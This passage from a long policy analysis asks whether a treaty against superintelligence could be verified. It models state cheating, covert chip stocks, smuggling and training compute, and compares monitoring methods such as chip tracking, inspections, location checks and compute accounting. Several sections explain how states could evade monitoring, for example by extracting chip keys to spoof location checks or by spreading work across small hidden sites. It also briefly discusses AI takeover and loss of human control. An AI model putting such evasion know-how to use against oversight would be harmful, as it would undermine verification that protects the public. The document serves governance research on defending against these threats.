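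This argument doesn't require capabilities to stop rising, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). But they also argue that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. More calculation keeps improving play in chess, but much of the error in forecasting elections comes from things nobody can know in advance, and they think trained teams with simple tools already get close to the best possible result. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than such teams at forecasting world events, or better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, superintelligence would give a government much less strategic advantage than the word implies.

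Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replies that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability comes more from tools and training than from biology, and that people will have AI among their tools. Their answer is good if everyone has the same AI, but it is weaker for a treaty, where the worry is that one state has a system its rivals lack.

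Some recent results are also evidence against a general ceiling near human level. In 2026, AI systems solved a famous open problem in mathematics by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. A computer can check the answer in mathematics, as in chess, so this result is little evidence about forecasting. But some skills that a military or an intelligence agency wants can be checked too. Genewein and colleagues list, among recent achievements, AI that found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that could give a user unauthorized privileges on a machine. An agency could exploit flaws like these within days, without waiting for the wider economy to adopt the technology. So although the normal-technology view is convincing about economic growth, it is much less convincing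 about the uses that would tempt a state to cheat.

The framework's proponents still hold to it, but have added a condition. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from AI that improves itself. In a note on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan doubts that one is close. Many software teams now have AI write almost all their code, yet the benefit to users is still unclear, because people do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify. But Narayanan accepts that a fully closed loop, with no people in it, could end human control, and thinks regulation would do better to target such a loop than to use compute thresholds.

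### The case for a plateau

Capabilities could also level off far below any physical limit. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, with friction slowing growth long before it runs away. Nobody knows where that friction would start for AI research. Present methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade, perhaps because developers run out of good data, though AI-generated data may fill the gap. Forethought also concedes that a shortage of compute for experiments could make returns collapse early, which would rule out the 11 or 12 orders of magnitude. Erdil and Barnett's sceptical figure of a single order of magnitude would equal about one year of recent progress.

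Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about the direction of AI progress from claims about its speed and scale. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic is good evidence for the direction and some evidence for the speed, but very little for the scale, so it doesn't settle how far capabilities will rise.

A plateau near human level would still leave a state with a lot to gain, because it would limit each system's ability but not the number of systems the state could run. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. But rivals would get most of the same savings, so they could more easily tolerate a cheater's lead.

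### What a state stands to gain by cheating

Governments act on what they believe about the ceiling on AI capabilities. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump said that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes this remark and argues that such language distorts policy. A leader who believes the remark will value a breakout as if the ceiling were very high, even if it is actually lower.

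A state complies with a treaty if the expected cost of getting caught exceeds the expected gain from cheating:

*p × L > (1 − p) × V*

Here *p* is the chance that other states catch the breach in time to stop it, *L* is what the cheater then loses, through sanctions or the end of the treaty's benefits, and *V* is the value of reaching the forbidden capability. Rearranging gives the detection that a treaty needs:

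*p > V / (V + L)*

The values below are invented to show how the condition behaves. The last column gives the number of months a covert project would have to last for inspectors to reach the required chance of finding it in time, assuming they have a 10% chance each month.

| Case | Gain (V) | Loss if caught (L) | Detection needed | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling | 1 | 2 | 33% | 4 |
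| High ceiling | 20 | 2 | 91% | 23 |
| High ceiling, heavier penalty | 20 | 40 | 33% | 4 |

When the gain is 20 times larger, the cheater's chance of escaping has to fall from two in three to one in eleven to deter cheating. In Gan's example, full automation cut breakout time to four to six months, which would give these inspectors a 34% to 47% chance of catching the cheater. That is just enough for deterrence under the low ceiling, but only about half of what the high ceiling requires. A heavier penalty could make up the difference, but only if the cheater believes that other states would impose it. Reaching a higher ceiling may also take longer and give inspectors more time, although a cheater doesn't have to reach the ceiling to gain a decisive lead.

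### When danger favours restraint

A high ceiling also increases the harm that everyone could suffer, including the cheater. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* on this risk. They fear human extinction if superintelligence has the wrong goals, as well as instability between states and misuse by malicious actors.

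Suppose that a successful breakout has a chance *q* of ending in a disaster in which the cheating state loses *D*. The expected value of success is then (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*. If *V* is 20, *D* is 100 and *q* is 10%, this value falls from 20 to 8, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 91% to 80%. If *q* is above about 17%, cheating has no expected gain, and the state would comply even without monitoring.

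Danger deters a state from cheating only if the state would share in the harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish a takeover by AI from a takeover by the people who control it. The second would be a catastrophe for the losers but would benefit the winners, so fear of it drives states to race. A state that thinks its rivals are cheating also won't expect its own restraint to avert the disaster, and it may prefer to reach the dangerous capabilities first. Inspections can therefore help even where the danger is great enough to deter everyone, because they show each state that its rivals are holding back too.

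*America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, published by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, contrasts Trump's talk of winning with the extreme risks that both countries face. Its case depends on whether leaders expect to lose control of superintelligence, which would give them a reason to stop, or expect it only to make them powerful, which would give them a reason to hurry.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

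A leading state might also persuade a rival to stay out of the race by giving it technology. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models two states that are both seeking a transformative AI breakthrough without knowing how much research it will take. In each period, either state can pay to do research, which may produce a useful discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. In the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently.

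If the leader shares its technology and the laggard agrees not to race, the leader is certain to finish first, the laggard gets technology without paying for the research, and both suffer fewer accidents. Whether they accept this deal depends on how many discoveries separate them. In one worked example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a fair chance of winning. When the gap is two, both sides accept. When it is three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share anything.

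Higher stakes can make this bargain easier. When Stafford and Trager lowered the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 and changed nothing else, the bargain failed at every gap because the leader had too little to fear. A high ceiling makes secret cheating more tempting, but it can also make a leader more willing to offer a deal.

The bargain can sometimes hold without verification. In one version of the model, the laggard can research in secret, and the leader learns of it only if there is an accident or the laggard openly uses its findings. The laggard is still better off not cheating if the breakthrough is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or severe. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over technology on a fixed schedule. Only one side's research is hidden in each version, and Stafford and Trager didn't show that the bargain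 holds when neither side can see what the other is doing.

Paying a laggard to stop racing can fail where sharing technology with it would work. A laggard that takes cash falls further behind, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this, so it refuses the deal at the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing.

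The main weakness of this bargain as a treaty to prevent superintelligence is that it ends the race but lets the leader continue until it reaches the breakthrough. Without verification, the bargain is also hardest to sustain when the breakthrough seems near, as many forecasters now think it is. Nobody has measured the gap between the United States and China in the model's units, so it is unclear whether the gap is the right size for the bargain to work.

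The shared technology may itself be dangerous. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), a later paper by Trager, Yoshua Bengio and others, warns that even joint safety research can advance dangerous capabilities or expose sensitive information. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Stafford and Trager's historical example, had the same problem. It offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. One study that Stafford and Trager cite finds that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme, but some others find that states which received civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons.

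## Judging whether dangerous training can be hidden

However large the prize for breaking a treaty, a state can only cheat in secret if it has enough chips that nobody else knows about. How many it needs depends on the compute that the forbidden capability takes to train, which changes every year. A state could hide the training if:

*n × c × T ≥ F ÷ g^t*

Here *n* is the number of undeclared chips, *c* is the useful FLOP each performs in a year, and *T* is the number of years the project can run before somebody stops it. *F* is the compute required to reach the capability with today's methods, *g* is the factor by which better software reduces that requirement each year, and *t* is the number of years from now. The right-hand side falls as algorithms improve, while the left-hand side rises for as long as states can divert newly made chips.

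### How much compute frontier models need

The largest training run with a public compute estimate is GPT-6 Astra's, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, estimates that it took about 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP, nearly twice as much as Grok 4. There may have been larger runs, because about half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

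These figures cover a finished model's pre-training and fine-tuning, but not the research that came first. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's reported cost of $5 million covered only a final run, not the hundreds of experiments behind it. A covert project that copies a known training method might need only enough compute for one run, while one that has to develop the method itself needs far more.

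Some frontier models also need much less compute than GPT-6 Astra. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took at most 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) calls this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. Even so, 8,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and at $40,000 each they would cost $320 million, which many governments could afford.

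### How fast better software lowers the requirement

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms yield a threefold gain each year, which is a reasonable central figure. At that rate, a capability that takes 9×10²⁶ FLOP today would take 3×10²⁶ in a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse's higher figure, which includes improvements made after pre-training, implies a gain closer to ninefold a year.

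The price of AI output has fallen faster still, by about fortyfold a year according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers compete harder, so they are a poor guide to training compute.

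The current pace of software progress is uncertain. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of open research questions from the AI Futures Project, names it as the main source of uncertainty about how well limits on compute would work.

Even without better software, a training run that was once at the frontier soon needs only a small share of a new data center's capacity. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 a single site could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than 20 times a month. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do so over 225 times a month by the end of 2027.

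### Training across many sites

In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results. Developers therefore put them close together and join them with very fast links, which is why frontier models have usually been trained at one enormous site. In distributed training, each site works alone for longer and exchanges results less often, so developers can spread the chips across several sites, though training becomes somewhat less efficient.

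Decentralised training has so far worked only at small scale. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful run reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used dedicated AI chips. If Grok 4 is taken as the frontier, this is about 5×10²³ FLOP, not much more than GPT-3 took. Secret training on consumer devices is unlikely. The AI Futures Project estimates that one frontier model would need 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and no government could enlist that many in secret.

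The limit of 0.1% probably won't last. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and as runs reach their maximum useful length, developers may spread training over more clusters. The leading companies therefore have commercial reasons to improve distributed training. A state with a few medium-sized sites connected by private lines would also find distributed training easier than volunteers connected over the internet do.

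A small project could try to make up for its lack of chips by training for longer, but this helps only up to a point. If software efficiency triples every year, a developer facing a run of more than about 11 months (1 divided by the natural logarithm of 3, or 0.91 years) would finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms and starting later. A year is therefore a fair period over which to judge what hidden chips could do.

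### Reinforcement learning and inference

Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to inference, because the model must attempt many problems before it can learn from the results. Each copy of the model can work on its own problems, so the chips running different copies don't need fast links to one another and can sit in different buildings. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training, less of it has to happen at one big site.

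IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that inference has become central to training and to making finished models more capable. It cites the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls on China. The H20 is about 20% faster at inference than the banned H100. An inspector who looked only for the best training chips would miss chips like the H20.

Counting in H100-equivalents has the same weakness, because the unit measures only arithmetic speed. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A treaty that capped each country's H100-equivalents would still allow much growth in the work those chips can do.

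A state can also avoid a large training run by stealing or downloading a finished model and using more inference to get better results, either by letting the model work for longer or by running many copies together. However, a state that wants a million AI researchers needs enough chips to run all of them for as long as they work. The shift to inference therefore makes a model's development easier to hide than its large-scale use.

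### Open-weight models as evidence of diffusion

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run and adapt the models. According to Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, open-weight models would match Claude Fable and Claude Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held. Open-weight models can already do work that an intelligence agency would value. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users.

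A gap of less than a year shows that methods spread quickly among well-equipped companies, but it is weaker evidence that a small group could train such a model from scratch. Most open-weight models come from Chinese technology companies, and the recent ones cost more than $100 million to train, though these companies manage with less hardware than their American rivals. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

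Open-weight models matter to a treaty mainly because a covert project can start from the best weights anyone has published. On its first day, the project would be no further behind the frontier than the best open model. If developers stopped publishing weights, that starting point would stop improving, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

### How many chips could go undeclared

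The most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that investigators could trace about 98.5% of existing chips. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could find most of the others through manufacturers' customer records. The scenario assumes that the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and in one branch a covert Chinese project has about 500,000.

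These two figures describe different things. The 1.5% is roughly the most that could escape, while the covert project is one particular case. The AI Futures Project also gives an 80% interval for what China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Applied to 200 million chips, the estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Share of world total | H100-equivalents |
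|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 80% interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median, before allowing for later detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the 80% interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| All untraced chips | 1.5% | 3 million |

The covert project in the scenario has 500,000 chips, a third of the median estimate, so anyone who plans around that number is assuming that inspectors do better than expected.

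It also matters whose chips make up the total. Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% to China's chips alone. If China held a tenth of the world's stock, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000 chips. But the interval in the table is a share of the world's stock, and 1.5% of that would be 15% of China's chips. Inspectors in China could then miss that many and still meet the 98.5% figure.

The estimates assume that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side competently. They also assume that both countries control all new chips afterwards, so the hidden stock can't grow. Larsen says members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and are still quite uncertain.

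### What chip smuggling suggests

Export controls are a real-world test of how well governments can track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The global share is twice what the AI Futures Project expects to escape tracing, and the smuggled compute is more than the scenario's covert project has.

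Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 of these. Epoch AI inferred the rest by estimating how many chips investigators missed, and its central assumption is that they detect about a quarter of diverted chips. As a check, it also estimated the size of China's grey market from reports about the number of sellers and their sales. This gave a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the cases of diversion. The two estimates agree fairly well, though both ranges are wide.

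Records can fail, as they did with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000.

A treaty's inspectors might still find smuggled chips. It is legal to sell these chips within China, and many may be in data centres that inspectors could visit and count. A treaty could also have the help of the country that receives the chips, while export controls have to work without it. But the smugglers were mostly private middlemen, and a government that prepared in advance could hide chips better. The AI Futures Project's 98.5% is plausible with Chinese cooperation, but not from present records alone.

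Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it, because chips can be rented remotely from other countries. A country could therefore declare every chip on its soil and still host another country's secret project. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that almost half of China's AI compute comes from smuggled chips and chips rented remotely from other countries.

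Investigators can sometimes identify hardware from a finished model. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that six recent models from four Chinese companies contain numerical patterns that match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy. The patterns suggest, but don't prove, that the companies trained the models on Blackwell chips. The method also needs the model's weights, which a covert project would keep secret.

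### What hidden chips could train

An H100 is rated at about 990 trillion FLOP per second at the precision developers commonly use in training, half its 8-bit speed. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that rating. A year has 31.6 million seconds, so one chip does about 1.25×10²² useful FLOP a year, which is *c* in the condition above.

Five hundred thousand chips do about 6×10²⁷ FLOP in a year, enough for six or seven training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's. At the world's average power use per chip, they would draw roughly a third of a gigawatt, more than OpenAI used at the end of 2023. Sixteen chips, which fit in two ordinary servers and cost about $640,000, do about 2×10²³ FLOP in a year, a little less than it took to train GPT-3. A treaty could hardly monitor training runs that small. Epoch AI warns that at 10²³ FLOP, even the number of published models could easily be four times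 its projections.

If software efficiency triples every year, it improves 243-fold in five years. In a year, the 500,000 chips could then achieve what would take 1.5×10³⁰ FLOP today, and the 16 chips could achieve what would take about 5×10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how long each set of chips would take to train a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and to complete the runs of 10²⁸ and 10²⁹ FLOP that Forethought's two papers assume for the first AI able to do all AI research.

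| Compute needed today | 500,000 chips, now | 500,000 chips, in five years | 16 chips, now | 16 chips, in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP (GPT-6 Astra) | 55 days | 5 hours | 4,700 years | 19 years |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 19 months | 2.4 days | 50,000 years | 206 years |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 16 years | 24 days | 500,000 years | 2,060 years |

A hidden project of 500,000 chips could therefore match today's frontier within two months if it knew the methods. After five years of rapid software progress, 16 chips still couldn't do so, but about 310 could if they ran for a year. A treaty could safely exempt very small clusters at first, but it would have to keep lowering the maximum exempt size.

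The number of years before 16 chips could do the dangerous training in a one-year run depends heavily on *g*, as the next table shows.

| Compute needed today | Twofold yearly gain | Threefold | Ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP (GPT-6 Astra) | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 19 | 12 | 6 |

Astral Codex Ten argues that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, states that don't trust each other can't make a deal, because anybody could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. It suggests they should finish what they want to do under the agreement within a few decades. The table implies they may have only about a decade, unless the agreement also slows algorithms research.

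Waiting to sign also increases the compute a cheat could hide. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a cheat can hide a fixed share of that stock and software efficiency triples each year, a covert project starts with about ten times as much effective compute for each year of delay. The AI Futures Project's figure of 200 million chips may be low. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a world stock of about 22 million at the end of 2025, which would reach almost 800 million by the start of 2029 if it kept growing at Emberson's rate.

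### Why a covert takeoff could still take years

The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, even if 500,000 chips can train a frontier model in two months. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. The covert project would need so long because getting from a frontier model to superintelligence takes much more than one training run. It also takes a long series of experiments, which need compute too.

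Larsen gives the AI Futures Project's best guess that a takeoff with a tenth of the compute takes six times as long, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Suppose the leading company would have completed its takeoff in one year with a tenth of the world's 200 million chips, roughly the share Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A covert project with 500,000 chips has a fortieth of that company's compute. If the rule holds over the whole range, the project's takeoff would last about 18 years, or between 7 and 28 across the 80% interval.

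The same calculation gives about seven and a half years with 1.5 million chips. With all 3 million untraced chips, it gives a little over four years, less than the five-year pause in Plan A. The promised decade therefore depends on keeping the covert project small.

The hardware may not last that long either. One participant in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thinks most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a covert project that couldn't replace its chips would lose most of them well before the end of a ten-year effort. But if software improved threefold each year, the gains would more than make up for the lost chips, provided the project could find or copy the improvements.

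How much a hidden project matters also depends on how many chips other countries keep. Kokotajlo suggests in the same discussion that 100,000 secret chips would give a state little advantage in a world full of monitored AI, but might give it a large advantage if everyone else had dismantled their chips. The opposing view is that a secret AI would be harder to exploit in a world without other advanced chips and robots, because rivals would notice the state building them.

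### Could a small group find a cheaper method?

All these estimates assume that software improves steadily. A sudden breakthrough could make a treaty based on counting chips useless. A critic of Plan A argues in the discussion that researchers will probably discover and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic cites Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks human-level AI will come mainly from researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find. Byrnes expects that once they find the right approach, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch.

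The human brain is the best evidence that there is a way to train dangerous AI on few enough chips to hide. A brain's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, which 16 H100s could perform in five years and 80 could perform in one.

A higher ceiling on software progress eventually makes dangerous training easier to hide. Even Forethought's low estimate of takeoff height, six orders of magnitude, would cut a 10²⁸ FLOP training run to 10²² FLOP, which a single H100 could finish in under ten months.

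But a small group may not be able to find an efficient method, even if one exists. Evolution took a very long time to produce the brain, and decades of research on small models haven't reproduced its efficiency. The seven largest training runs in Epoch AI's database all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, so success at the frontier has so far coincided with large amounts of compute.

Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion claims that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that the improvements work only, or work best, in large training runs. If that is right, the 243-fold gain greatly overstates what five years of research would do for a small cluster. If only a tenth of the progress, measured in orders of magnitude, carried over, sixteen chips would gain a factor of 1.7. The participant offers no evidence for the 90% figure, but researchers could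 test it by trying recent methods on small models.

A breakthrough by a small group seems less likely than steady progress at large companies, but inspections of data centres offer the least protection against it. Countries whose treaty depends only on inspections are therefore relying on no such breakthrough happening.

### How far open research helps covert projects

Plan A would make AI research public, so a covert project could read about every new algorithm. The AI Futures Project accepts this because it thinks algorithms would leak anyway, and because companies have less reason to race for discoveries they can't keep to themselves. To limit what covert projects gain, the plan would have most progress come from larger training runs and would steer research towards advances that don't spread easily, such as methods that need very large machines.

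backslashN objects that openness is safe only while every cluster large enough to use the published methods is under monitoring. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this condition may already be failing. The 500,000 chips of the scenario's covert project could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days. A commenter on the scenario adds that new techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerous, in which case a covert project wouldn't need a large training run at all.

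Publication under the plan may also discourage research less than hoped. Companies would still profit from being first, and many researchers want to publish. Romeo Dean, who helped write the scenario, has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation.

The critic who fears a breakthrough that would let dangerous AI be trained with little compute would restrict what researchers may tell one another, as the United States has done with some military technology since the Second World War. Kokotajlo replies that this would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and the evidence that a system is safe, though he is open to stricter rules if there is political support for them. Secrecy would also do little to stop the most capable potential cheats, the Chinese and American governments. If their officials had access to each other's laboratories, both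 governments would learn of an efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret.

Restrictions on publication are thus more useful against small groups than against the states that sign the treaty. In both cases, the danger of a published method depends on its hardware requirements. Regulators would have to judge how much hardware a method needs before it is published, because nobody can withdraw it once others have read it.

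## Choosing how to monitor compute

Once a training method is public, the parties to a treaty can only control the hardware that runs it. Their inspectors have to find the chips that matter and then check what the owners do with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus mostly on chips already under supervision. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for unsupervised chips to fail first as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips.

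### Following chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to find, because nearly all of them pass through a few companies. ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC does almost all of the advanced manufacturing and packaging. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production by shutting down a handful of plants. Koopmanschap and Barten think no state could secretly build a plant for frontier chips today, because such plants are too large and complex.

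Inspectors would need access to chip plants that are mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, so an agreement between the United States and China would depend on other governments too. Tracking chips exposes manufacturers' customers and order sizes, but nothing about anyone's models. It should cost little compared with the chips. Manufacturers already keep sales records, so a treaty body could start with those records within weeks.

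Chips sold before the treaty are harder to account for. Public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced, or 5% of the total. That would be more than three times the share that the AI Futures Project expects to stay untraced. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which it built from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the chips.

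### Inspections and remote location checks

A treaty body can send inspectors to find out where chips are. They would count the chips in each declared data centre, check them for tampering and install cameras to make sure nobody removes the chips. This could begin almost immediately, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the *Summary* of its own verification research. MIRI is a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

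A full count would take longer. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. A hundred teams, each spending a week per site, could visit all 1,325 in about three months. The estimate dates from 2023 and is probably too low, but many of those sites hold no AI chips.

The secrets that inspections reveal are a bigger drawback for a state than the expense. A visitor to a data hall learns how many chips the owner has and how it connects and guards them. A government would be especially reluctant to reveal this at a military site.

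Remote location checks are less intrusive because they require no visit and reveal only a chip's approximate location. A chip answers signals from servers in known places, and the servers time the replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, an owner can delay a reply but can't make one from a distant chip arrive quickly. A quick reply therefore proves that whatever sent it is near the server.

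Nvidia plans to require location checks from companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date. It also cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Checks that accurate could detect a chip's move from Singapore to Shanghai, but not its move to a neighbouring building.

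The weak point of location checks is the private key, a secret number that each chip uses to sign its replies. According to MIRI, current chips can't stop a well-equipped attacker from extracting the key. The attacker could then have another machine sign replies from the right place while the real chip worked somewhere else. Location checks are useful against smugglers now, but they won't be reliable against governments until chips are much harder to open.

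### Searching for hidden sites

Satellites can observe data centres without a state's permission, and they reveal only what the state could not have refused to show. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

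Electricity records have a similar limit, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night, just as data centres do. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. Inspectors also can get the records only if the utilities cooperate.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. If somebody does, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The lower figure rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

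In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a covert project has 500,000 chips. With 10,000 chips per site, it would need 50 sites, and satellites would have a fair chance of finding at least one. With 1,000 chips per site, each building would look ordinary, but the project would have to staff, supply and connect 500 of them.

MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres. Secret data centres become harder to find as distributed training improves, while chips still come from a narrow supply chain. Chips are also closer to what a treaty would regulate, since many data centres never train AI. The case for tracking is strongest for chips not yet made. Where sales records for older chips are missing or false, searching for the chips is still the only option.

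### Accounting for chip time

After finding the chips, inspectors must check that nobody is using them for forbidden training. In compute accounting, the operator keeps a log of what every chip did in every hour. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a database of this kind for AI companies. Inspectors then verify as much of the log as they can and ask whether the remaining chip time would be enough for a violation. It isn't enough if:

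*u × n × c × T < F*

Here *u* is the share of chip time that inspectors can't verify, and *n* is now the number of declared chips. As before, *c* is each chip's useful FLOP per year, *T* is the time in years, and *F* is the compute needed for the forbidden training.

Suppose a country declares ten million H100s and the treaty bans any run as large as GPT-6 Astra's, about 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP. To rule out one such run in a year, inspectors could leave no more than 0.75% of that year's chip time unexplained. If they left 5% unexplained, the country would have the equivalent of 500,000 secret chips, even if it had declared every chip it owned. Inspectors therefore need to account very accurately for how large declared stocks are used, and if they look only for undeclared chips, they could miss the bigger problem.

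A company can start a log quickly and cheaply, but showing that the log is accurate is harder. Most engineering research on verification is about how to do that.

### Re-running samples of the work

Inspectors can pick jobs from the log at random, run them again and compare the results. If a share *f* of the entries is false and inspectors re-run *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one false entry is:

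*1 − (1 − f)^k*

If 1% of the entries are false, 300 random samples give a 95% chance of catching at least one. Re-running one job in a hundred takes only about a hundredth of the original compute.

Re-running a sample of logged jobs requires the operator to share secrets with inspectors, who need its code and data, and often the model's weights as well. The re-runs would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which MIRI's report calls "a tall order". The same program can also give slightly different results on different runs, so inspectors need to distinguish harmless variation from fraud. A dishonest operator could design jobs to pass a partial check. Sampling also tests only what is in the log, so inspectors need another way to find work that the operator left out.

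### Measuring power

One way to look for missing work is to measure the electricity that chips use. Sensors outside a chip show when it is busy and roughly what kind of work it is doing, without reading its code or weights.

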